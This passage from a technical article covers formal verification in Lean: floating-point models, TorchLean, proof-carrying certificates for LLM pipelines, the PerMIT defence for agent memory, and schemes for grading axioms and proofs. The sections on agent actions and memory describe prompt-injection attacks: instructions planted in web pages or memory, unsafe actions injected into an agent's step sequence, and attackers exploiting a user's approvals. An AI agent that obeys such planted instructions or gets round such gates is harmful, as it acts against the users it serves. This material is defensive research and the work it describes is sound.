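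Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as another way to deal with rounding error. If all activations are multiples of one number and all weights are multiples of another, then the exact products of weights and activations, and the sums of those products, are all multiples of a step size equal to the two numbers multiplied together. As long as the accumulated rounding error is less than half a step, rounding the output to the nearest multiple gives the exact result. The drawback is having to train an accurate network within these restrictions.

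### Lean's built-in floats

For most of Lean 4's history, the kernel knew almost nothing about floats. The older documentation of Lean shows the declaration of addition:

```lean
@[extern lean_float_add]
opaque Float.add : Float → Float → Float
```

`opaque` means that the kernel cannot unfold the function's definition, and `extern` makes compiled programs call a C routine instead. A program could add 0.1 and 0.2, but the kernel could not compute the result, so proving anything about it required native evaluation or an extra assumption. The functions were opaque because machines differ in small details, such as which bit pattern they return for NaN ("not a number", the result of 0/0). If Lean's logic had fixed one answer and a machine had returned another, native evaluation could have proved a contradiction.

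This changed in August 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes new definitions of `Float` and `Float32` as wrappers around a logical model, in which a float is a bit pattern and arithmetic is an ordinary Lean function. The kernel can now check this line by calculation:

```lean
example : 0.1 + 0.2 != 0.3 := rfl
```

People who write specifications now have to choose between logical equality (`=`) and the floating-point test (`==`). The statement `nan = nan` is true because both sides are the same object, but `nan == nan` returns false. The test treats zero and negative zero as equal, although they are different objects and therefore not logically equal.

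Lean's floating-point model covers addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, comparisons and some conversions. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*, other functions are opaque. Proving that the sine of 0 equals 0 still requires native evaluation. Exponentials are not on the list of modelled operations either, so the kernel cannot evaluate softmax.

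Compiled Lean programs do floating-point arithmetic with the processor's own instructions instead of the logical model. Lean's developers have tested extensively that the two match, but they have not proved it. The match also depends on other native code leaving the processor's floating-point settings alone. For example, if a C library switched the rounding mode, a compiled sum could differ from the model's result.

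### TorchLean's numerical models

George and colleagues designed TorchLean while floats were still opaque, and they built their own models. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* distinguishes four meanings of an addition, which for 16777216 + 1 are:

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | 16777217 |
| `FP32`, which computes in the reals and then rounds | 16777216 |
| `IEEE32Exec`, which works on bit patterns | `0x4B800000`, the pattern for 16777216 |
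| Lean's runtime, or a GPU | whatever the machine returns |

The bit-level model, `IEEE32Exec`, includes infinities, NaN, and positive and negative zero. To add two finite numbers, it decodes each into an integer times a power of two, adds them exactly, rounds the sum and packs it back into 32 bits. The model is useful for checking what a 32-bit calculation does in edge cases, but proofs about packed bits are laborious.

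`FP32` is easier to reason about because it treats each operation as the operation on real numbers followed by rounding to the nearest float, without representing the bits. Rounding changes the result by at most half the gap between neighbouring floats. Users can add up these errors through a network with ordinary algebra.

A theorem for each basic operation links the two models. TorchLean's *BridgeFP32* gives the general form:

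$$\mathrm{toReal}(\mathrm{op}_{\mathrm{exec}}(x,y)) = \mathrm{fp32Round}(\mathrm{op}_{\mathbb R}(\mathrm{toReal}\,x,\ \mathrm{toReal}\,y)) .$$

Running the bit-level operation and reading off its value gives the same number as doing the operation on real numbers and rounding. The theorems cover basic arithmetic, square roots and fused multiply-add, and similar ones cover comparisons. They require the result to be finite, which excludes NaN and overflow, because neither corresponds to a real number. They do cover extremely small numbers, which count as finite.

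A badly written softmax can easily overflow. Suppose two labels have scores of 100 and 99. The exponential of 100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, but the largest finite 32-bit float is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Both exponentials become infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. Subtracting the larger score from both scores first leaves 0 and −1, and the first label gets its correct weight of about 0.73. The two programs compute the same function over the reals, so any theorem about that function applies equally to both.

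TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* describes how a real-number guarantee can carry over to `FP32` once the rounding error has a bound. If the real output exceeds a threshold by at least δ, and the `FP32` output differs from the real output by at most ε, the `FP32` output also exceeds the threshold whenever ε < δ. For a classifier, the winning score may fall by ε while another rises by ε, so the margin must be more than 2ε. The calculation at the start of this section correctly fails the test ε < δ, because its real value exceeds zero by 1 and the error bound for the first addition is also 1.

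TorchLean has error bounds of this kind for linear layers and some small two- and three-layer networks. Another theorem shows how to widen the intervals from bound propagation so that they also contain the `FP32` output of a two-layer ReLU network. Modern image classifiers are much larger, but the same method should extend to more layers if the errors don't grow too large.

The endpoints of an interval are also floats, so computing them can introduce rounding error. TorchLean therefore rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. For 16777216 + 1 this gives [16777216, 16777218], and subtracting 16777216 leaves [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. Rounding both endpoints to the nearest float would give [0, 0], which excludes 1. George and colleagues prove for individual operations that the outward-rounded interval contains the exact result.

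TorchLean's theorems about sums also assume a particular tree of additions, which specifies which numbers to combine first, so they don't cover a GPU that uses a different tree. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes another recent Lean library, Tunnell's FP, with proved error bounds for sums that run from left to right and for sums that combine numbers in pairs.

The bit-level model is slow, which is why the controller search took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean and 0.015 seconds in Python. A processor adds two floats in a single instruction, while `IEEE32Exec` has to decode, align, add, round and repack them in software. FloatLib reduces this kind of slowdown by proving that faster software returns exactly the same results as a slow definition. For an 8-bit format, for instance, it can store the answers for all 65,536 pairs of inputs in a table. FloatLib still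 does the arithmetic in software, though, so it is impractical for training large networks.

### What remains assumed

A fast program therefore uses the machine's arithmetic, and a theorem about `IEEE32Exec` applies to it only if the two agree. TorchLean expresses this condition as a type class, a named bundle of operations or statements that Lean can look up automatically. In simplified form it is

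```lean
class RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec where
  add_bits : ∀ a b : Float32,
    bits (a + b) = IEEE32Exec.add (bits a) (bits b)
  -- and a similar line for each other operation
```

A theorem can take this bundle as a hypothesis. Its proof can then replace a runtime addition with the modelled one, use the linking theorem to relate that to `FP32`, and apply the error bounds to compare the result with real arithmetic. TorchLean's *BridgeInitFloat32* states that nothing in the file proves the runtime correct. Anyone who applies the theorem has to supply the agreement between the runtime and the model. `#print axioms` does not list this agreement because it is a hypothesis, not an axiom.

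Since the August change, `Float32` addition has had a definition, so part of this agreement can now be settled mathematically. In FloatLib, George and colleagues prove that their arithmetic matches Lean's new model for addition and subtraction of finite numbers and for square roots. These proofs relate Lean functions to one another, so the match between the processor's instructions and Lean's model still has to be tested.

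GPU execution requires a much larger assumption. TorchLean declares each native routine, such as batched matrix multiplication, as an opaque function with a Lean type. The routines are implemented in C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. Lean can check the shapes of the inputs and outputs, but TorchLean's *External Tools and FFI* notes that Lean does not inspect the compiled code. Some routines also call Nvidia's libraries, which may choose between several algorithms.

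TorchLean ties each routine to an operation in the computation graph and requires their outputs to agree approximately under declared conditions, including number format, memory layout, rounding mode and order of addition. If developers have only tested the agreement, TorchLean records it as a "runtime conformance assumption". Separate contracts state that basic GPU operations match the model bit for bit, and these contracts imply error bounds for finite results.

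If a GPU routine adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, it cannot match any single tree of additions bit for bit on every input. Users must then either choose a deterministic routine, which may be slower, or prove approximate agreement with an error bound that holds for every order the routine might use.

Exponentials raise a similar problem on any processor, because the floating-point standard does not fix their results and libraries differ. `FP32` defines an exponential as the exact real value, rounded, which suits proofs but doesn't describe a particular library. For rigorous bounds, TorchLean can call Arb, an outside library that computes intervals at high precision. Lean can check that Arb's output decodes to a certain pair of fractions, but unless someone writes a Lean checker for the bounds, we have to trust Arb that the true value lies between them.

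## Proofs about the steps around a language model

Bound propagation needs a property written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for "this answer is true". Large language models also have far more parameters than any network in the verification competition. Another strategy is to prove properties of the ordinary programs that use the model's output and leave the model itself unverified. LeanGuard does this for a shop's policy on tool calls.

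*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, published in May 2026 by Koomullil of the company Ascendr, applies this strategy more widely and describes 22 types of certificate. Each certificate is a Lean record that holds data, such as the claims in an answer and their scores, together with proofs about the data. Lean accepts the record only if the proofs pass its checks. Language models produce much of the data, so several types also need an oracle assumption, which is that a learned model or a person has judged something correctly.

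The approach comes from a patent-analysis system that Koomullil (2026) described a month earlier in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*. In that system, a language-processing program scores how well a product matches each element of a patent claim. Lean takes the scores as given and checks the calculation of overall coverage. The compiled proofs mostly concern that calculation, and the other analyses have only informal proofs. The one case study uses an invented patent claim.

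### Checking an answer against its sources

Many systems retrieve documents and give them to the language model before it answers, but the answer can still contradict them. In Koomullil's opening example, a medical tool retrieves a drug label that requires kidney function of at least 25, then reports that a patient's measurement of 22 is within the permitted range. The rest of the answer is well supported, so a score that measures only support comes out at 95%, and the tool releases the answer.

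Koomullil's grounding certificate also takes account of contradictions. A second call to a language model splits the answer into single claims and gives each one a weight. For every claim and every retrieved passage, a model then gives three scores that add up to 1: one for "the passage supports the claim", one for "the passage contradicts it" and one for "neither". The program keeps each claim's highest support score and highest contradiction score and compares them with two thresholds:

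| | Low contradiction score | High contradiction score |
|---|---|---|
| High support score | supported | contested |
| Low support score | unknown | contradicted |

With thresholds of 0.7 for support and 0.5 for contradiction, a claim that scores 0.45 and 0.71 is contradicted. Let W be the share of the total weight that belongs to claims with a given status. The program releases the answer exactly when

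$$W_{\text{supported}} \ge \theta_e \quad\text{and}\quad W_{\text{contradicted}} + W_{\text{contested}} \le \theta_r .$$

Suppose an answer consists of 20 claims of equal weight, of which 19 are supported and one is contradicted. The supported share is 0.95 and the contradicted share is 0.05. If θₑ is 0.9, the answer passes the first condition, and the result depends on θᵣ:

| θᵣ | Second condition | Result |
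|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 ≤ 0.05 holds | released |
| 0.04 | 0.05 ≤ 0.04 fails | blocked |
| 0 | 0.05 ≤ 0 fails | blocked |

Koomullil's experiment used a threshold of 0.05, at which the rule would also release the medical answer if the false claim about the kidneys makes up the remaining 5%. Koomullil acknowledges that contradictions below the threshold can get through but notes that the certificate still records them. Only a threshold of zero guarantees that any contradicted claim with positive weight blocks the answer.

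The main Lean theorem about this certificate is that if the program releases an answer, the contradicted and contested claims have a combined share of at most θᵣ. The proof is very short because the record's definition already contains the release rule. The record must also include proofs that the statuses follow from the scores and the shares follow from the statuses. These proofs are more useful than the theorem because they prevent a faulty program from reporting a contradicted share of zero while listing a contradicted claim.

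Everything else depends on two oracle assumptions in the axiom list. `SignedSupportOracle` is the assumption that the scores are right, and `DecompositionOracle` is the assumption that the list of claims faithfully represents the answer. The retrieved documents may also be wrong, in which case a false claim can count as supported.

To avoid blocking a whole answer because of one bad claim, Koomullil adds an operation that removes claims and keeps the set with the greatest total weight that meets every rule. One example has five claims: a diagnosis, a recommended drug, how often to take it, an allergy check and a follow-up schedule. The sources contradict the allergy check and don't settle the follow-up schedule, so the program drops both. It also drops the drug recommendation, because another rule allows one only with a supported allergy check. The remaining answer contains the diagnosis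 and a dosing frequency for a drug it no longer names, so it isn't fit to send to a doctor even though it meets all the rules in the example.

### The grounding experiment

Koomullil tested the release rule on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers of one to three sentences from the relevant paragraphs. In 300 cases, GPT-5 altered a claim, for example by negating it, and a panel of three models judged whether the result contradicted the sources. A majority of the panel found a contradiction in 264 cases, which formed the test set. Koomullil used 203 unaltered answers to measure how often the rule wrongly blocked an answer.

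| Method | Contradictions caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Release rule, θₑ = 0.50 | 100% | 6.4% |
| Release rule, θₑ = 0.90 | 100% | 22.7% |
| Similarity between answer and passages | 100% | 26.6% |
| Contradiction scores alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 29.2% | 26.1% |

The similarity row gives that method's lowest rate of false blocks among the settings that caught everything. The release rule does much better at θₑ = 0.50, but its advantage is small at 0.90, the value registered in the protocol. Contradiction scores alone did nearly as well as the best setting of the full rule. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking a capable model whether the sources contradict each claim, which doesn't involve Lean.

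The result also depends on how the program presents the passages. Koomullil's definition scores each passage separately, but the experiment joined them into one text first. Scoring them separately raised false blocks at θₑ = 0.50 to 35.0%, worse than the similarity method, because no single passage supports a claim that combines facts from two.

The perfect catch rate also calls for some caution because GPT-5 produced the contradictions, was one of the three judges, and supplied the scores that detected them. The test set therefore favours contradictions that GPT-5 can recognise. The answers were also short, and one claim in a two-sentence answer usually has far more than 5% of the weight, so the experiment provides little evidence about long answers like the one with 20 claims.

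Koomullil ran three versions of the protocol and rewrote three of the six hypotheses before the final version. One earlier hypothesis was that the similarity method would never catch more than 30% of contradictions, but it caught all of them at strict settings. All six hypotheses passed in the final version, but this is weak confirmation because Koomullil had seen earlier results when rewriting three of the hypotheses. The measured rates are more informative than the number of hypotheses that passed.

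### Stability under paraphrase

A search system often finds relevant documents by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system scores each document by the inner product of its embedding d with the query's embedding E(x) and returns the documents that score above a cut-off. Rewording the query changes E(x), which may move a document's score below the cut-off.

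For this certificate, a program supplies the query x, a list of paraphrases, a list of edits that change the meaning, and the embeddings of all these texts. Let R be a bound on the distance from E(x) to the embedding of any listed paraphrase. The theorem is that for every listed paraphrase x′ and every document embedding d of length at most 1,

$$\big(\langle E(x),d\rangle - \langle E(x'),d\rangle\big)^2 \le R^2 .$$

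The two scores differ by ⟨E(x) − E(x′), d⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of E(x) − E(x′) times the length of d, and so at most R. If R is 0.12 and a document scores 0.84, every listed paraphrase scores at least 0.72. The theorem therefore guarantees that the paraphrases stay above a cut-off of 0.70, but it gives no guarantee for a cut-off of 0.75.

The proof needs no facts about the model that computes the embeddings, because the data includes the embeddings' values. It covers only the listed paraphrases, so it guarantees nothing for a question worded another way. The axiom list includes `ParaphraseOracle`, which represents the assumption that the paraphrases keep the meaning and the other edits change it. Lean lists this assumption because the record's definition refers to it, but the proof never uses it, and the inequality would also hold for a list of unrelated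 texts.

Two facts of ordinary mathematics also enter as axioms. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the other is the rule

$$\langle u-v,\,w\rangle = \langle u,w\rangle - \langle v,w\rangle .$$

The Lean version of the rule is false. It applies to lists of any length, and its subtraction stops at the end of the shorter list, so subtracting the empty list from u gives the empty list. If u and v are both empty, the rule makes the inner product of the empty list with w equal to zero. If only v is empty, the rule then gives 0 = ⟨u, w⟩ − 0, so every inner product must be zero. But the inner product of [1] with itself is 1. Any statement follows from this contradiction, as it did from the speedometer axiom.

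Adding the hypothesis that the lists have the same length would repair the axiom. Embeddings from one model always have the same length, and the inequality is a standard result for such lists, so the practical conclusion still holds. But the Lean proof doesn't support this conclusion until someone repairs the axiom. Koomullil describes the axiom as standard mathematics that Mathlib will eventually replace with a proof, but it can't be proved as currently stated. It appears in the axiom list as `innerProd_sub`, so an auditor who read its statement could find the error.

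A small R does not by itself make an embedding useful, because a model that gave every text the same embedding would have R = 0 but could not distinguish any two queries. Koomullil therefore adds a separate test that every paraphrase must be closer to the original than any of the edits that change the meaning. He treats passing this test as the premise for relying on the certificate.

GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 HotpotQA questions, and three other models checked them. The premise held for 30% of the questions with a commercial embedding model from OpenAI and for 20% with an open one. Koomullil had registered targets of 80% and 60%. Short questions are difficult because one added word can reverse the meaning, as when "Was the director of Jaws born in Ohio?" becomes "Was the director of Jaws not born in Ohio?" A paraphrase such as "Is Ohio the birthplace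 of the person who directed Jaws?" keeps the meaning but changes almost all the wording.

A second experiment replaced the questions with 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens. The premise held for all 64 with the commercial model and for 63 (98%) with the open one. These rates are much higher than for the questions, but people usually type short queries into a search system. The ten highest-ranked documents still changed under 63% of paraphrases with the commercial model and 73% with the open one. The theorem allows this because documents can change order even when their scores move by less than R.

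### Conditions on an agent's actions

The third certificate uses Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about programs. Each tool has a precondition, which must hold before the agent uses the tool, and a postcondition, which relates the state after the tool runs to the state before. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old drafts. The precondition for deleting a file might be that the file exists, belongs to the user, is more than 30 days old and is in a permitted folder. The postcondition is that this file is gone and everything else is unchanged. The agent could then delete the user's 52-day-old draft in a permitted folder, but not a file that belongs to the team.

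The record for one step contains the proposed action, the states before and after it, and proofs that both conditions hold. A longer record joins several steps and includes a proof that each begins in the state where the previous one ended. Lean proves that every step in such a record satisfies its conditions.

This proof depends on no axioms, not even the three standard ones. It takes the required facts from the record, and in a concrete case the kernel can confirm them by calculation, for example by checking that 52 is greater than 30. Of the 46 declarations that Koomullil audited across all the certificate types, 17 have an empty axiom list, including all those in this family. None uses `sorry` or native evaluation.

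Even when the list of axioms is empty, the safety guarantee rests on other assumptions. As with LeanGuard, the gate needs accurate facts and the agent must have no way around it. The conditions must also rule out the actions that people consider unsafe. Koomullil makes this last point, noting that a proof's lack of axioms does not make its conditions the right ones.

Koomullil gave a GPT-5 agent nine tools and five tasks in a test file system. He first planned to hide malicious instructions in the text the agent read, but GPT-5 ignored them more than 95% of the time, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's sequence of steps. Some accessed files outside the permitted folder, such as the system's password file. Others deleted recent files or other people's files, or exceeded a limit on deletions. This is a fair test of a gate, which has to work even when the agent misbehaves.

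| Protection | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| Deny-list of forbidden text patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Preconditions | 12 of 18 (67%) |

Neither method blocked any of the six legitimate deletions and similar actions in the test. With so few cases, the true block rate for preconditions could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 89%, all below the registered target of 95%.

Six unsafe actions, a third of the total, got through because no precondition excluded them. One moved a recent file. The rules protected recent files from deletion, but the rule for moving files didn't mention their age. The other five were deletions in a task that allowed five, and the gate blocked the sixth. Koomullil argues that the gate was right to permit these five, and that it blocked 12 of the 13 actions aimed at a condition someone had written down. That is accurate about the gate, but the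 test had classed all 18 actions as unsafe, so either the limit of five was too generous or the test was wrong about those deletions. People have to settle that by deciding what the agent should be allowed to do, because the proof would be equally valid with any limit.

The experiment's block rate is also stronger evidence about the file-system rules than about the compiled theorem. Koomullil calls the gate Lean-checked, but he describes the experiment's code as a self-contained Python project, and the example sequence of actions in the Lean code is three steps on a counter.

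### Protecting an agent's memory

A web page can also plant an instruction in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, and the agent may follow it weeks later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with Lean proofs about the interface between an agent and its memory.

PerMIT trusts only what the user has typed or confirmed on screen. The main language model, which chooses the actions, cannot read anything else in memory. Instead, it receives a handle, a label that stands for the hidden text. A second model can read the hidden text but has no tools. If the main model tries to pass a hidden value to a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email, a gate displays the exact value, and either the user or another language model must accept or reject it.

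The first theorem, Action Integrity, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity, the second theorem, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, matching starting states and the same random choices, but with any hidden text whatever:

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1)=\mathrm{DT}(\rho_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1)=\mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2).$$

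DT is the complete record of what the system displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is everything the main model did. If an attacker changes the hidden text and DT stays the same, Beh stays the same too, so any influence from the hidden text must show up in the displays.

These theorems have more content than Koomullil's. His certificates check the record of a particular answer or action, and the definition of the record already contains much of each theorem. Jiang and colleagues define an interpreter for the memory interface and prove their results for runs of any length. In the proofs, the main model is an arbitrary function of the input it has received, so the results hold even if the model is badly trained or behaves badly.

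The user's approval is the weak point, because both theorems still hold if the user confirms an attacker's email address. Confirming an address for a lunch invitation also approves it for the email tool in general, so the agent may later send a bank statement there without asking again. The theorems also assume that the system labels the source of each text correctly, keeps stored text unchanged and displays values faithfully.

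Jiang and colleagues tested a working version on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attack lies dormant in memory until a later session. With a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded 10% of the time on two of the four language models and never on the other two. These successes don't contradict the theorems, because the gate had approved the values. When a language model decided what the gate accepted, no attack succeeded. The smaller models in this role made the agent less useful, partly because they sometimes rejected harmless values.

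According to the paper, the axiom report shows that the main theorems depend only on `propext` and `Quot.sound`. Jiang and colleagues go further than most by listing ten differences between the Lean model and their written specification. Some make the Lean result stronger, such as treating the second model as part of the attacker, but others leave gaps. For example, if the system cancels a tool call after the user has accepted some of its values, the specification keeps those approvals for later use, but the Lean model does not. That case is proved only on paper, as are the results about sharing memory among many users.

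Writing the Lean proof exposed three mistakes in the specification. In one, the system sent the main model an acknowledgement of pasted text. Pasted text counts as untrusted, so an attacker could have affected what the model saw without changing the displays, and Reasoning Integrity would have been false. A test could easily have missed this because the acknowledgement contained none of the pasted text. The acknowledgement now goes elsewhere.

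Jiang and colleagues also state that Lean does not check whether the deployed program matches the Lean model. A programmer who forgot to put one sensitive tool behind the gate would break the protection without changing any theorem or its axiom list. The Lean source and the full axiom report are available only on request, so most readers can't yet check either.

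## Sorting assumptions into tiers

For Koomullil's theorem about paraphrases, an axiom audit prints six names: the three standard axioms, `innerProd_sub`, `cauchy_schwarz_sq` and `ParaphraseOracle`.

This list does not show which assumptions could be proved in Lean and which could not, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the theorem needs to know. For example, `cauchy_schwarz_sq` is a textbook inequality that nobody had yet proved in the form this project needs, and a Lean programmer could replace it with a proof. The list treats it the same as `ParaphraseOracle`, which stands for the judgement that certain rewordings keep a question's meaning and cannot be replaced with a proof by any amount of programming.

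Several projects have therefore introduced tiers. Some grade an assumption by what supports it, and others grade a result by how much of it people or programs have established. Koomullil does both, and a good grade on one scale doesn't imply a good grade on the other. His theorem about releasing an answer is "compiled", because Lean has checked it, but it depends on two oracle assumptions. A theorem about chains of any number of processing steps adds no assumptions to those of the individual steps, but it is only "specified", meaning that he has stated it precisely and not yet compiled it.

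### Four tiers of assumptions

To discharge an assumption is to replace it with a proof. Koomullil sorts axioms into four tiers, which differ mainly in what would discharge them:

| Tier | Example | What would discharge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kernel axioms | `propext` | Nothing, since ordinary Lean mathematics starts from them |
| 2. Mathematical placeholders | `cauchy_schwarz_sq` | A Lean proof |
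| 3. Cryptographic assumptions | `HashCollisionResistant` | In Koomullil's view, a Lean version of the hash function |
| 4. ML or human oracles | `ParaphraseOracle` | Nothing, though test results can support them |

Of the six names above, the three standard axioms belong to tier 1, `cauchy_schwarz_sq` and `innerProd_sub` to tier 2, and `ParaphraseOracle` to tier 4. Proving the two tier 2 placeholders would remove them from the list. Koonce's 30 axioms about calculus and gradients, which would also have been in tier 2, are now all theorems or definitions.

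Koomullil audited 46 declarations, of which 17 depend on no axioms. The other 29 use various combinations of the standard axioms and ten named assumptions: three placeholders, two cryptographic assumptions and five oracles. The 17 include definitions, which make no claims, so the figure overstates how many results were proved without axioms. The published audit has six entries for the certificates about agents' actions, and none of the six depends on axioms. Three define record types, two are theorems, and one is a worked example.

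Koomullil describes the five oracles as persistent, because no future library will remove them:

| Oracle | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| `ParaphraseOracle` | The listed rewordings keep the meaning and the listed edits change it | Results on paraphrases with known labels |
| `SignedSupportOracle` | The scores for support and contradiction are right | Agreement with experts on texts from the same field |
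| `DecompositionOracle` | The list of claims represents the answer | How often the claims add up to the original answer |
| `StepConfidenceOracle` | A reasoning step is at least as likely to be correct as its score | People's grades for individual steps |
| `IIDSamples` | Repeated samples from a model are independent and follow the same distribution | Logs of how the system drew each sample |

For each oracle, Koomullil also asks for a description of the inputs it covers and a schedule for repeating the tests. The support scores, for example, must be retested every month and whenever the documents or the scoring model change. This may be the most practical part of the scheme, because a regulator or customer can ask for each oracle's test results.

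### Testing the tiers

Koomullil lists the tiers from most to least trustworthy, but that order is a poor guide to how much damage a bad axiom can do.

The placeholder `innerProd_sub` is in tier 2 even though it is false and therefore makes any statement provable. Tiers classify axioms by subject, in this case standard mathematics, rather than by whether they are stated correctly. Testing the axiom on a few small examples of subtraction between lists of different lengths would have exposed the error. `cauchy_schwarz_sq` also applies to lists of different lengths, but it passes the same test if the inner product ignores the extra entries, because they can only increase the larger side of the inequality.

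`ParaphraseOracle` has the opposite character. Its declaration is

```lean
axiom ParaphraseOracle : String → List String → List String → Prop
```

This line names a relation between a text, a list of rewordings and a list of edits, without asserting that the relation holds in any particular case. If we interpret the relation as always true, every theorem that mentions it still holds, so the axiom can't cause a contradiction.

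The real assumption enters when someone builds a certificate for a particular text, because the record requires a proof that the relation holds for that text. The relation has no definition, so only another axiom can supply the proof. Koomullil's worked example uses one called `example_paraphrase_oracle`, and he leaves axioms of this kind out of his count of five. An auditor should look for them in the axiom list of every concrete certificate, because someone has to judge whether they are true. A false one makes the certificate misleading about that text, but nobody can use it to prove that 1 = 2.

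The Tier 3 assumption that a hash function is "collision-resistant" is false if it means that no two files have the same hash. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash. There are more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so some files must share one. Assuming otherwise as an axiom might cause no trouble while the hash function is only a name in Lean, with no definition. Koomullil expects adding the real definition to discharge the assumption, but it would produce a contradiction.

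Cryptographers mean something weaker, that nobody can find a collision with a feasible amount of computing. This is hard to state precisely for one fixed function, because some short program always exists that prints a collision, even if nobody knows which program it is. The usual solution is to define collision resistance for a family of hash functions, against all efficient algorithms. Proving that version would imply that P ≠ NP, so it would take far more than a Lean definition of SHA-256. The evidence for collision resistance is that many capable people have tried to find collisions and failed. That is good evidence but not a proof, so tier 3 looks about as persistent as tier 4.

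The other assumption in tier 3, `DecodeAlgorithmDeterministic`, doesn't seem cryptographic. If it means that a deployed model always produces the same text from the same starting point, whether it holds depends on the hardware, and some GPU sums vary from run to run.

A system can also record an assumption without asserting it. *Eigenius* (Will, Brown and Fuchs, 2026) describes a database that gives every scientific claim one of four grades. A claim is "declared" if somebody has stated it, "observed" if it comes from an outside source such as an instrument, "derived" if a computation produced it from supported premises, and "verified" if it has a formal proof that the database has rechecked. Only a formal proof counts as establishing that a claim is true, so the database can hold two contradictory measurements without making every other statement provable.

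As a demonstration, Will and colleagues recomputed a study published in *Nature*. All 52 derived conclusions held, and the recomputation exposed four discrepancies in the original. Because of this caution, the database can report what supports an observed claim but can't use the claim as a fact in a proof. That restriction seems about right for paraphrases.

### Five levels for results

A scheme for grading results appeared in November 2026. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, borrow the idea of a maturity model from engineering, where NASA, for example, uses nine levels to separate laboratory concepts from equipment that is ready to fly. Their levels apply to single claims, not to whole projects:

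| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | A claim and proof in ordinary prose |
| 1 | A Lean statement whose proof contains `sorry` or uses a custom axiom |
| 2 | A proof that is complete in itself but relies on level 1 lemmas, uses native evaluation, or needs too much memory to save |
| 3 | A proof that the kernel accepts, with only the three standard axioms beneath it |
| 4 | A level 3 proof that follows Mathlib's conventions and has passed review by its maintainers |

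Every claim gets two scores. The technical score T measures how complete the proof is. The credited score C also reflects whether the Lean statement matches the source, which a person has to judge.

The technical score follows a weakest-link rule. Let p(v) be the level of claim v's own proof, ignoring the lemmas it uses, and let D(v) be the set of those lemmas. Then

$$T(v)=\min\Big(p(v),\ \min_{u\in D(v)}T(u)\Big),$$

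with one exception. If v's own proof is complete but some of its lemmas are only at level 1, then T(v) is 2.

For the credited score, the auditor gives each statement a cap c(v). The cap is 4 if the statement is faithful to the source, 2 if it covers only a special case and the auditor records it as such, and 0 if it is weaker than the source or about something else. Let S(v) contain every claim beneath v, at any depth, whose technical score is below 3. Then

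$$C(v)=\min\Big(T(v),\ c(v),\ \min_{u\in S(v)}c(u)\Big).$$

If S(v) is empty, the last term counts as 4.

Suppose the source claim about the toy classifier is that "cat" beats "dog" for every brightness from 0 to 255. The author has deleted the false axiom `pixel_max` and added the hypothesis x ≤ 255 to `always_cat`, whose proof now uses the lemma `dog_bound` directly, but `dog_bound` still contains a `sorry`. Someone else has written `dim_cat`, a complete proof that "cat" wins whenever x is at most 100, and presents it as a proof of the whole claim.

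| Claim | p | T | c | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dog_bound` | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| `always_cat` | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| `dim_cat` | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For `always_cat`, T would be min(3, 1) = 1, but the exception raises it to 2. Its statement and its one unfinished lemma are both faithful, so C is also 2. Both scores will rise to 3 once someone proves `dog_bound`. `dim_cat` has the best proof in the table but gets no credit because it leaves out more than half of the range. If its author had presented it as a special case, its cap and credited score would both be 2.

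Suppose the author had forgotten the hypothesis in `dog_bound`, so that it claimed 2x ≤ 510 for every number x. The technical score of `always_cat` would still be 2, but the lemma's cap would be 0, which would reduce the credited score of `always_cat` to 0. This is a sensible warning, since the lemma would be false and nobody could prove it.

Finished lemmas don't affect the credited score. As with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the auditor needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17.4 million lines. Mickus and Petkevičius report that the people who checked it compared its statement with Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis and ran independent proof checkers on the rest. Under their rules, the proof would score 3 on both scales.

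Level 2 is the least informative grade because it covers very different situations. The kernel accepted one check, of a 17,926-step schedule, in two and a half minutes, but the machine ran out of memory while saving the file. That check gets the same technical score as a proof that depends on a false lemma admitted with `sorry`. A reader could distinguish the two immediately from a list of their axioms.

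### An audit of ten missions

Mickus and Petkevičius tried their model on a campaign hosted by Prove2Me, a website where people and AI agents build Lean proofs together. The campaign is looking for ways to multiply two n-bit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. Each of its ten missions concerns a number κ > 0 and a target of the form

$$\text{time} \;\le\; c\,n\,(\log n)^{1-\kappa}\quad\text{for all large } n .$$

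On 15 November 2026, the website marked 254 of the campaign's 289 entries as proved, or 88%. The missions themselves looked less finished:

| Missions | Website's label | T | C | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proved | 3 | 3 | The full claim |
| 2 | Proved | 3 | 2 | A special case with fixed tables of numbers |
| 2 | Open | 2 | 2 | Faithful, with one lemma missing |
| 3 | Open | 1 or 2 | 0 | The Lean target omits the source's conditions |

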